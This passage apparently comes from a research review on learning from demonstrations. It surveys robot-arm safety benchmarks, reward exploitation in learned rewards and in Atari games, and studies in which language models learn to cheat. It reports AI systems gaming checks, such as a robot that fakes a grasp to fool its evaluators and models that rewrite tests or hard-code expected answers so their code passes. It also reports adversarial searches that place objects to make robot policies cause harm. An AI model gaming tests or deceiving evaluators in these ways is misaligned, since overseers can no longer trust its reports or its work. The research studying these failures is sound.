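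They created the missing examples by bending recorded routes. They moved the midpoint of a route by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. Some of the altered routes hit other cars or left the road. For these cases they added a collision loss,

L = (1/N) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

where the sum runs over the N cells of a map seen from above. B is the predicted probability that the car will occupy a cell, and O is 1 if something else is already there and 0 if not. The loss is zero when the predicted path is clear. A similar loss penalises leaving the road. To discourage the policy from merely continuing its previous motion, they also hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

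In one test, the policy had to pass a parked car in 20 variations of the scene. The plain clone collided about half the time, as did the version that added altered routes and the version that then added the new losses. Only the final version, which ignored the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, cut the rate to 10 per cent. Some variations began at such a high speed that even a good driver might have crashed. This small test suggests that a penalty for harm may achieve little when a full-strength imitation loss works against it.

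Accuracy in predicting the demonstrator was again a poor guide to safety. The plain clone predicted recorded driving more accurately than the final policy, which drove far better. Bansal and colleagues also tested the final policy by intervention, showing it the same scenes with and without a stop sign, and with and without other vehicles. It responded correctly in all of them. A test like this can show whether a policy responds to the hazard or to something that usually accompanies it.

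### Eight limits for a robot arm

Robot policies now learn from far more demonstrations, so the older failures don't show how careful current policies are. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan and colleagues measured this directly by checking existing policies against eight limits in two standard simulators.

| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 newtons |
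| Strongest contact of any kind | 200 newtons |
| Movement of an object outside the task | 5 millimetres |
| Tilt of an object while the arm carries it | 15 degrees |
| Downward slip of an object in the grip | 2 centimetres |
| Torque at any joint | 87 newton-metres |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None |

The software applies only the limits that make sense for a task. Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, for example, so the tilt limit doesn't count there. A run is unsafe if it breaks any applicable limit, even for one time step. For most limits, a severity score then measures how serious the violation was:

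severity = min(1, (measured value − limit) / (severe level − limit))

The severe level for force is 400 newtons, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst violation.

On tabletop tasks, fifteen of the eighteen policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs, but each of the fifteen was unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. More successful policies were not reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 25 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but was safe less often, in 72 per cent of runs compared with 77 per cent.

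Kitchen tasks were harder, and 38 to 56 per cent of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy. Five of the nine kitchen policies were tested from the same set of starting conditions. The table, calculated from the published rates, splits these five policies' safe runs into successes and failures.

| Policy | Success rate | Safe runs | Safe successes | Safe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
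| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 33.7% | 17.5% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 11.7% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 44.2% | 5.9% |

Success nearly doubled from the first policy to the last, while the share of safe runs stayed near 50 per cent. Progress still brought a benefit, since safe successes nearly doubled too, but they rose only because the policies succeeded more often. In every row, a little under half of the successes were unsafe.

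In the kitchens, where the relevant limits applied, about 40 per cent of runs exceeded the limit on contact force and 47 per cent tilted a held object too far, but fewer than 5 per cent moved another object by more than 5 millimetres. Much of the kitchen result therefore concerns pressing too hard or tilting held objects. Pushing other objects was a bigger part of the problem on the tabletop.

### How much depends on the limits

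The force limits come from a standard for robots that work alongside people, although no people appear in these scenes. A wine glass might break at far less than 200 newtons, while a solid cupboard might survive far more, so Fan and colleagues rescored the same runs with different limits. The figures are averages over policies.

| Limits | Unsafe share of tabletop successes | Unsafe share of kitchen successes |
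|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 100 newtons | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit of 500 newtons | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| 500 newtons, 50 millimetres, 30 degrees and 176 newton-metres | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The choice of limits can change the tabletop figure by a factor of fifteen, so the finding that one success in five is unsafe depends on the limits used. Many force violations on the tabletop lasted a single time step (a twentieth of a second), and simulators do not model brief impacts very accurately. If a force violation must last at least two steps to count, 26 to 46 per cent of kitchen successes are still unsafe. The ranking of the policies changed less than the percentages did.

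Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the limits. In 26 of the 58 tasks, every policy that succeeded did so unsafely at least some of the time. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by any policy broke a limit. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the policies share a fault or the task requires firm contact with the drawer.

They also ran a small test on a cheap physical arm, using a policy trained on 200 demonstrations from the same arm. It put the requested item in a box in 26 of 40 runs, but in four of those 26, the item slipped or fell too early and landed in the box anyway. One of the researchers judged the runs from video, which could show slips and moved objects but not forces. The test confirms that unsafe successes happen outside simulators, but it is too small to estimate how often.

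### Hazards before, during and after the task

Luo and colleagues included a task in *SafeStage*, the benchmark with the bottle on the coffee can, only if they had confirmed that a robot could complete it safely and that there was also a direct, unsafe way to do it. They sorted the 97 tasks by when a careful robot would first act differently. In 27 tasks, the danger is there at the start, as with the bottle. In 40, it arises along the way, for example when the robot carries a dumbbell near a pair of glasses. In the other 30, it remains afterwards, for example when the robot leaves a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf.

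Four policies attempted each task 30 times in simulation, without training on the benchmark. They succeeded in 34 per cent of runs, and 71 per cent of those successes were unsafe. The policies had the most difficulty with hazards present at the start. In 92 per cent of runs with such a hazard, the robot moved the requested object before dealing with whatever depended on it.

Lack of skill explains part of this. If a policy completes one move in about a third of its attempts, it would complete two in a row in only about a ninth. But lack of skill alone would not produce a violation rate of 92 per cent, because a robot that tried to move the bottle, failed and ran out of time would not count as unsafe. The policies mostly reached for the can without first trying to move the bottle.

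Luo and colleagues also tested whether telling the policies to be safe would be enough. One version of the instructions added a general request to work safely. Another described the hazard and the precaution, for instance that the can must stay where it is until the bottle is somewhere safe. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the rate of safe success.

| Hazard | Task only | General request | Specific warning |
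|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30.5% / 3.8% | 29.4% / 3.9% | 15.8% / 2.8% |
| Along the way | 34.8% / 17.1% | 34.8% / 17.1% | 23.4% / 9.2% |
| Afterwards | 35.2% / 5.6% | 36.0% / 6.4% | 25.8% / 4.3% |
| All tasks | 33.7% / 9.8% | 33.7% / 10.1% | 22.0% / 5.9% |

The general request made almost no difference, and the specific warning made things worse. A person given the same warning would move the bottle first. One possible explanation is that the demonstrations never covered the hazard, so the policies never learned to clear a bottle out of the way. Another is that the policies handled the longer instructions poorly because they were trained on short ones. Success fell for all three kinds of hazard, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

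### Searching for the worst case

The tasks in *SafeStage* are new to the policies in several ways at once. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed much less. They kept familiar tabletop tasks and their instructions, and added one object, such as a knife or an obstacle. Their program tracked the arm's path and moved the object a little closer to it each time, until the policy caused the intended kind of harm or the object had been moved ten times.

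Six policies did harm in 65 to 96 per cent of runs on average after a deliberate search adjusted an object's position. Because the search was deliberate, these figures don't indicate how often the policies would cause harm in ordinary use. Even before the adjustment, however, the policies did harm in 39 to 57 per cent of runs. The better policies were more vulnerable. A policy that reliably follows the demonstrated path will also reliably hit an object placed on it. OpenVLA completed 77 per cent of the original tasks and did harm in 65 per cent of the altered runs, while its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97 per cent and did harm in 91 per cent.

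Two policies controlling physical robot arms succeeded in more than 90 per cent of ordinary runs. But when researchers put a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's way, the arms grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials.

These measurements give the best current evidence for harm from a hazard missing from the demonstrations, because the task, room and instructions stay the same, the policy can do the original task, and only the hazard is new. Zhang and colleagues also found that a policy's internal signals differ between safe and unsafe runs. They trained a small network to use those signals to stop the arm before it did harm. On tasks the network had seen in training, this cut the rate of harm from 91 to 31 per cent. The policy's internal signals therefore seem to contain some information about the danger, although nothing in its training taught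 it to respond.

### Were the demonstrators careful?

Whether a policy inherited its demonstrator's care depends on how careful the demonstrator was, but the main results of *SafeVLA-Bench* and *SafeStage* cover only the policies. A policy that breaks a limit in 46 per cent of its successful kitchen runs has copied its demonstrators faithfully if 46 per cent of their demonstrations also break one, but has lost most of their care if only 5 per cent do.

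The steady share of unsafe successes among the five kitchen policies slightly favors the first explanation. Violations caused by copying errors should become rarer as policies improve, whereas those learned from a shared habit in the demonstrations should persist. People who steer a robot by remote control usually cannot feel how hard the arm is pressing, so they could easily get into the habit of using too much force. But the share could also stay steady because some tasks cannot be done within the limits. The better policies may also succeed at more of the hazardous tasks, which could hide a real improvement in safety.

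It is also unclear whether cloning causes the unsafe runs. Two of the tabletop policies were trained further with reinforcement learning, and 76 and 78 per cent of their runs were safe, well within the range of the cloned policies. As Fan and colleagues point out, neither kind of training penalises reaching the goal unsafely.

The damage-scoring experiments in *OopsieVerse* are an exception. The researchers knew which demonstrations were harmful, and removing them made the cloned policies much safer. Policies therefore inherit some care from demonstrations, but the driving clones of Codevilla and colleagues show that a careful demonstrator is not enough. The missing comparison for the tabletop and kitchen policies should be fairly easy to make where a simulator can replay the recorded demonstrations, because the software that scores the policies could score the demonstrators against the same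 eight limits.

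## Do agents exploit rewards learned from demonstrations?

The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon because hitting targets raised its score. Inferring the reward from demonstrations avoids that kind of mistake in a written reward, but the agent still maximises the inferred reward and may exploit errors in it. Researchers have found agents exploiting learned rewards in several settings, although some of the best-known cases involve rewards that were not learned from demonstrations.

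### Rewards that pay for every step

Adversarial imitation learning, of which GAIL is the best-known version, trains an agent alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that they came from the demonstrator rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with D. Training alternates between the two networks.

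Engineers have to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that this choice can matter more than anything the discriminator learns. One common formula is

r = −log(1 − D)

D lies between 0 and 1, so this reward is never negative. The agent gets no more reward once a run ends, so it has a reason to keep the run going.

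One example has two ordinary states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. For each step, a fully trained discriminator outputs the fraction of the demonstrator's steps that make the same move, divided by the sum of that fraction and the corresponding fraction for the agent.

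| Step | Share of demonstrator's steps | Share of agent's steps | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

With a discount of 0.99 per step, the demonstrator's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or 1.78, and the agent's route earns 2.44. An agent that went back and forth forever would earn 34.8. The discriminator correctly gives the backward step no reward, but that step lets the agent collect 0.69 again.

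Retraining the discriminator doesn't solve the problem. If the agent copies the demonstrator perfectly, so that D is 0.5 for both correct steps, the direct route earns 1.38. Adding the backward step raises the total to 2.05, even if that step still earns nothing itself, so the agent can get more reward by departing from the demonstrations.

Another common formula, r = log D, has the opposite fault. It is never positive, so each step brings a penalty and the agent gains by ending the run early. Suppose a walking robot imitates well enough to keep D at 0.5. Its reward is −0.69 per step, and walking for 1,000 steps gives a discounted total of −69.3. If the robot falls at its tenth step and the discriminator assigns a 99 per cent probability that the fall was the agent's, the total is −10.2, so the robot scores much better by falling than by walking.

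A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents commonly learned to end episodes early instead of imitating the demonstrations.

Another experiment tested how much of an agent's success could come from the reward formula alone. A simulated hopping robot received the always-positive reward from an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The robot had no demonstrations, but it learned to stay upright and scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a cloned policy scored. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything from the demonstrator.

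The same formula failed when speed mattered. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent completely failed to learn what people had shown it.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the discriminator also score what happens after a run ends. They treat the end as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, with a learned reward instead of an automatic zero. In the three-state example, an agent that copies the demonstrator perfectly would then earn 0.69 at every step, including those after it reaches the goal, for a total of 69.3. A backward step replaces one of these rewards with zero and lowers the total to 68.6, so the direct route earns more. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

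In these cases the demonstrations were adequate and the discriminator worked correctly. The fault was an assumption that engineers had unknowingly built into the reward, so replacing the written reward with a learned one had moved the specification problem without solving it.

### Judging by the background

A discriminator can also tell the demonstrator from the agent by details irrelevant to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) used 100 demonstrations of people steering a simulated robot arm to lift a red block. An agent trained with an improved form of adversarial imitation scored about 165 out of 200. When the researchers added a blue and a green block that played no part in the task, its score dropped to about 30.

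The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. Any other arrangement had to be the agent's, so the discriminator could be right every time without using any information about the arm. It classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's. The agent did much better when the researchers started its training runs from the demonstrated arrangements, which made the memorised positions useless for telling the two apart.

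The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at imitating. At first the agent moves clumsily, so the discriminator can tell it from the demonstrator by its movements. As the agent improves, this becomes harder, and the discriminator has to rely more on the background. The reward then no longer depends on how well the agent does the task, and the agent's performance falls. A cloned policy, which has no discriminator, did about equally well with and without the extra blocks.

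This is a failure of a learned reward but not quite gaming, since the agent could not choose where the blocks started. A similar reward could lead to gaming if it depended on where the extra blocks were at each moment. The agent could then increase its reward by causing a side effect, pushing the extra blocks into positions from the demonstrations.

Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses the first ten frames of each run. Neither the person nor the agent has done much by then, so any feature that distinguishes their early frames is probably irrelevant. Training penalises the discriminator whenever it separates these frames better than chance. With the extra blocks present, the penalty raised the score from about 30 to 180. The method also depended on randomly distorting the images during training, without which it scored only about 10. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*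 (2023) tries to make the discriminator ignore irrelevant features without specifying them in advance.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

Clearer cases of exploitation come from Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first cloned a policy from an expert player's games and then improved it with a learned reward. An annotator repeatedly compared two clips of play, each 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to give each clip a total reward R that explained these choices, on the assumption that

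P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A clip worth 2 points more than another should therefore be preferred 88 per cent of the time. In some versions, the researchers also created comparisons automatically by marking demonstration clips as better than clips from the early policy. The annotator was usually a program that picked the clip with the higher game score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one.

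The reward model kept learning throughout training from new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. To test the finished rewards on their own, the researchers took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the originals, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did far worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed.

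The table gives average scores in these three games for the expert and for agents that did not have a frozen reward.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Agent trained on the game score | Agent trained with continuing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes partly to timing. The learned reward tracked the game score fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. If a reward arrives slightly before the event it is meant for, an agent may be able to collect it repeatedly without completing the event. Comparisons also give little information about the size of a difference, because an annotator gives the same answer whether the scores are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100.

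Human annotators unintentionally introduced other errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes game the learned reward by letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

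The rewards in these experiments came mainly from comparisons and less from demonstrations. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents exploit learned rewards, but weaker evidence about rewards inferred from demonstrations alone. Using the demonstrations in the comparisons helped in the three games in the table. In Private Eye, comparisons of the agent's own clips seriously hurt performance unless the researchers added the automatic comparisons.

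McKinney, Duan and colleagues call this kind of breakdown a relearning failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, which studies it in small decision problems and simulated control tasks. They point out that most earlier work measured only the performance of an agent trained alongside the reward. A reward can pass that test because it is accurate about that agent's behaviour, but a new agent may try things the first one never did.

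### The reappearing key and the fake grasp

Another case involving Montezuma's Revenge is easy to mistake for exploitation of a learned reward. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent that scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. Partway through the game, the agent waited for a key it had already collected to reappear, then took a route the demonstrator had not taken. The paper describes this as a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen had not known about, while OpenAI's notes accompanying the code call it "a flaw in the emulator".

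The agent's reward was the ordinary game score, not a reward inferred from the demonstration. The demonstration only supplied starting points, and the agent did not imitate it. Training began near the end of the recorded game, and once at least a fifth of the agent's attempts matched the demonstrator's score from there, the starting point moved slightly earlier. This let the agent find rewards that it would almost never have reached by random play.

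The case therefore shows that demonstrations do not prevent such behaviour when they serve only as starting points. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) presents the freedom to depart from the demonstrated behaviour as an advantage, and it may be one when the goal is a game score. It is also debatable whether what the agent did with the key counts as gaming, since the designers wanted a high score and the agent gained its extra points by collecting more diamonds.

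Another well-known case used human comparisons instead of demonstrations. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short videos and chose the one closer to a successful grasp. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The learned reward accurately reflected what the evaluators approved of, but they could not judge depth from the video. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

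A reward inferred from demonstrations could have a similar fault if the learner saw only the camera images. The gripper covers part of the object in a successful demonstration, so a reward based on how much of the object is covered would fit the recordings well. A robot could also earn that reward by holding its gripper in front of the lens.

### What a learned reward responds to

Learned rewards, like cloned policies, can depend on spurious features. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for this dependence in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They recorded a skilled policy, labelled every step with the true reward, and trained a network to predict the label. Inferring a reward from real demonstrations should be harder because they lack these labels.

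In their simplest test, an agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The agent hid the goal from view when it stood on it, so the network learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise, a rule that fits every recording. The researchers confirmed this with images they made by hand. The learned reward was close to 1 with no goal on the grid, close to 0 with a goal in both corners and the agent standing on one of them, and strongly negative with many goals.

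An agent trained on this reward still behaved well, even on the grid with two goals, because covering a goal was the only way to make one disappear. Michaud and colleagues describe a world in which the agent would fail. If touching some object removed all the goals, the reward would lead the agent straight to that object, and it would destroy the goals its designers wanted it to reach.

The reward learned for the Atari game Seaquest mostly responded to the score display, which changes whenever the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, so the network learned to respond to the ball instead. Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier. Across the two games, with and without the display, agents trained on the learned rewards earned 35 to 58 per cent as much as agents trained on the true rewards. This loss is large but much smaller than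 the collapse in the frozen-reward experiments.

These results help balance collections of striking failures. *AI Finds A Way* presents 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, most told for the first time by the researchers involved, including one about a system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to fake success. Such anecdotes show that exploits happen, but not how often, because few people write up a run in which a flawed reward caused no trouble.

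*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examined what makes rewards learned from people's comparisons of behaviours more likely to be wrong. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the comparisons and missing information about the state all made the problem worse. Policies that optimised a wrong reward generally moved away from the behaviour on which the reward had been trained, and ended up with a high learned reward but a low true one.

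*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes a policy that fails altogether from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. A competent policy with the wrong goal is more worrying for side effects because it can reach states that an incompetent one would not.

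### Why a small error can cause a large loss

A learned reward can be very accurate on average over its training data and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a careful route past a vase is truly worth 6 points and a route that breaks the vase is worth −4. In 1,000 training runs, 999 take the careful route and one breaks the vase. The learned reward correctly gives the careful route 6 points but gives the other route 8, an error of 12. The average error over the training runs is only 0.012 points, but an agent that maximises the learned reward breaks the vase every time and gets a true reward of −4 instead of 6.

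The loss of 10 points is called regret, the difference in true reward between the best policy and the one the agent follows. Training error weights each behaviour by how often it occurs in the data, while regret depends on what the agent does after training. If a behaviour makes up a fraction p of the data and the learned reward is wrong about it by e, it adds p × e to the average error. If p is 0.001, the average error can be as low as 0.1 even when the learned reward is wrong about that behaviour by 100 points.

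Collecting more recordings of the same kind helps less than one might expect. With one broken vase in 10,000 runs, the same mistake would add only 0.0012 to the average error, and the agent would behave just as badly. If no demonstrator ever breaks a vase, the mistake adds nothing to the error. The better demonstrators are at avoiding harm, the less their recordings can correct a learned reward that overvalues harm. A KL penalty reduces the risk that the agent will exploit such a mistake, but doesn't remove it.

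### Rewards that are wrong but harmless

Not every wrong reward is dangerous to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the reward an agent is trained on, and J₂(π) the expected total of the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

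The agent could switch from π to π′ and score higher on its own reward but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1 point. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but unhackable, because a choice of rooms that earns more reward never has a lower true value. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is truly worth twice as much.

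Getting the size of the rewards slightly wrong can also be harmless. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. A reward of 1 for each room is then unhackable. The same reward would be hackable if the kitchen were worth 3, because the robot would still prefer the attic and bedroom, which are truly worth 2.5 points together, to the kitchen alone.

This tolerance disappears once policies can act at random, even for the attic and bedroom reward that was safe before. A robot that cleans only the attic, on nine days out of ten, averages 0.9 on both the learned reward and the true one. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 on the learned reward and 1 on the true one. The first robot scores higher on the learned reward but lower on the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

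Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on one never lowers the score on the other. They proved that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them treats all policies as equally good. The result still holds when the agent is restricted to policies that score well on its own reward. A reward inferred from demonstrations will almost never rank every policy correctly, so it will almost always be hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such rewards are probably better used as an aid to training a policy than as a specification to maximise.

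The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It includes any harmful improvement, however small the harm and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Few people would worry about a robot that cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it doesn't show that a given agent will cause damage. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more practical because it compares the agent only with its starting policy.

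Developers can't rely on a gradual decline to warn them either. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the learned and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the learned one kept rising. A team that stopped checking while both rewards were rising would have had no warning.

### Continuing feedback

In the Atari experiments, the most effective protection was to keep correcting the reward during training. Whenever the agent found a loophole, clips of the new behaviour soon appeared in the annotator's comparisons. The annotator marked them as worse, and the reward model learned to stop rewarding them. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when some comparisons were wrong, but they found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

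The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play, or about nine hours of work per game at the researchers' rate of 750 comparisons an hour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The human work is therefore modest for a game, but people can correct a loophole only after the agent has exploited it. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot might break several vases before the next round of comparisons.

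Feedback also corrects only behaviour that the annotator can recognise as bad. The people who compared videos of the fake grasp were giving continuing feedback, and from it the robot learned a grasp that only looked real to them. The annotator who rewarded easy hits in Pong could have kept comparing clips without fixing the problem. Most of the Atari annotators were programs that had access to the true score, so continuing feedback succeeded there partly because no agent could fool those annotators.

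*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the repaired reward is no longer hackable. But the guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, so if that policy breaks vases, the new one may too.

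### Several reward models instead of one

Another safeguard is to train several reward models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose three models each score the careful route at 6 points but score the route through the vase at 14, 8 and −3. The average for the vase route is 6.3, so an agent that maximises the average score breaks the vase. An agent that uses the lowest score for each route compares 6 with −3 and takes the careful route. Inverse reward design used the same worst-case planning to keep the Lavaland robot off the lava.

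The Atari work offers only a limited and discouraging test of such ensembles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, introduced the comparison method that Ibarz and colleagues built on, and used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which clips to show people. Ibarz and colleagues found that this worked no better than choosing clips at random and slowed training, so they used a single model. Their finding is about how to choose clips, however, and doesn't show whether an ensemble would have stopped agents from exploiting a frozen reward.

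An ensemble can help only if its members make different mistakes. In the grid world of Michaud and colleagues, the rules "no goal is visible" and "the agent has reached the goal" fit the recordings equally well. If the first rule is easier for a network to learn, ten networks may all learn it and give an empty grid full reward, and anyone who treated their agreement as a sign of certainty would miss the error.

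A hand-made test can expose such an error before any agent trains on the reward. Michaud and colleagues used only a few altered images to discover that their reward function rewarded missing goals. For a household robot, engineers could edit a recording so that a vase is broken at the end, then check whether the learned reward falls. But they would have to think of testing for a broken vase, and a reward that passes could still have a loophole that nobody tested for.

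## What language models learn from demonstrations that contain gaming

A language model can learn to game a task by copying examples, without maximising any reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with sample answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. This is behaviour cloning applied to text, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one).

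A model that copies a program written to fool its tests might learn only that trick, or it might become more inclined to cheat in general. The second outcome is plausible because the model's earlier training text includes many descriptions of people who cheat and what else they tend to do.

### From harmless tricks to wider misbehaviour

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of gaming in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Some of the models went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a much broader kind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case that gave the effect its name, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

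In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same gaming examples and again found broader misbehaviour. Very similar examples without the gaming did not cause it, so the gaming was responsible. Harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused broader misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that such data shift the model away from the helpful character its developers trained it to adopt.

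### A few cheats among thousands

Those datasets consisted largely of bad or odd examples, whereas a developer is more likely to include a few by accident. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied that situation with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly when a model has cheated.

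They collected 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced without encouragement. The filter kept them because a solution that rewrites the test counts as a pass, just as a robot's success test passes a run in which a bottle falls.

Models fine-tuned on these solutions almost never cheated at first, so a developer who tested them at that stage would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent during this training, although neither learned to cheat under the same reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Some other models were more resistant, and Llama-3.1-8B never started cheating.

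The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Cheating then spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Most of these cheats hard-coded the expected answers, unlike the cheats in the demonstrations. The model had apparently learned something more general than one way of cheating, although another language model labelled these solutions and agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges.

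Removing the cheating demonstrations before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 per cent of puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. Filtering robot data by damage also helped, but filtering worked better on the puzzles because the researchers could identify every cheat exactly, which is possible in few real tasks.

### Correct answers reached by suspicious reasoning

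Even a perfect filter on answers may not stop a model from learning to game tests. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A correct solution would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one. When urged to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, the model did so 28 per cent of the time.

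The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, chose honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats. They checked the resulting 146 examples partly by hand. They then deleted the instruction that encouraged cheating and fine-tuned the model on its own honest answers. Afterwards, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction during training, the same kind of honest data made the model cheat less.

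The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer, which was part of the training text. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In one example, it considered working around the faulty test but then wrote a correct program. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce this kind of reasoning without being told to, and the reasoning sometimes led to cheating. Filters on robot data can similarly let through a careless run that happens to end well.

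Another possible explanation is that a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from unrelated data, as Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). For example, a student trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher with a preference for owls develops the same preference. The effect depends on both models sharing the same starting model, so someone reading the lists would find nothing to filter out.

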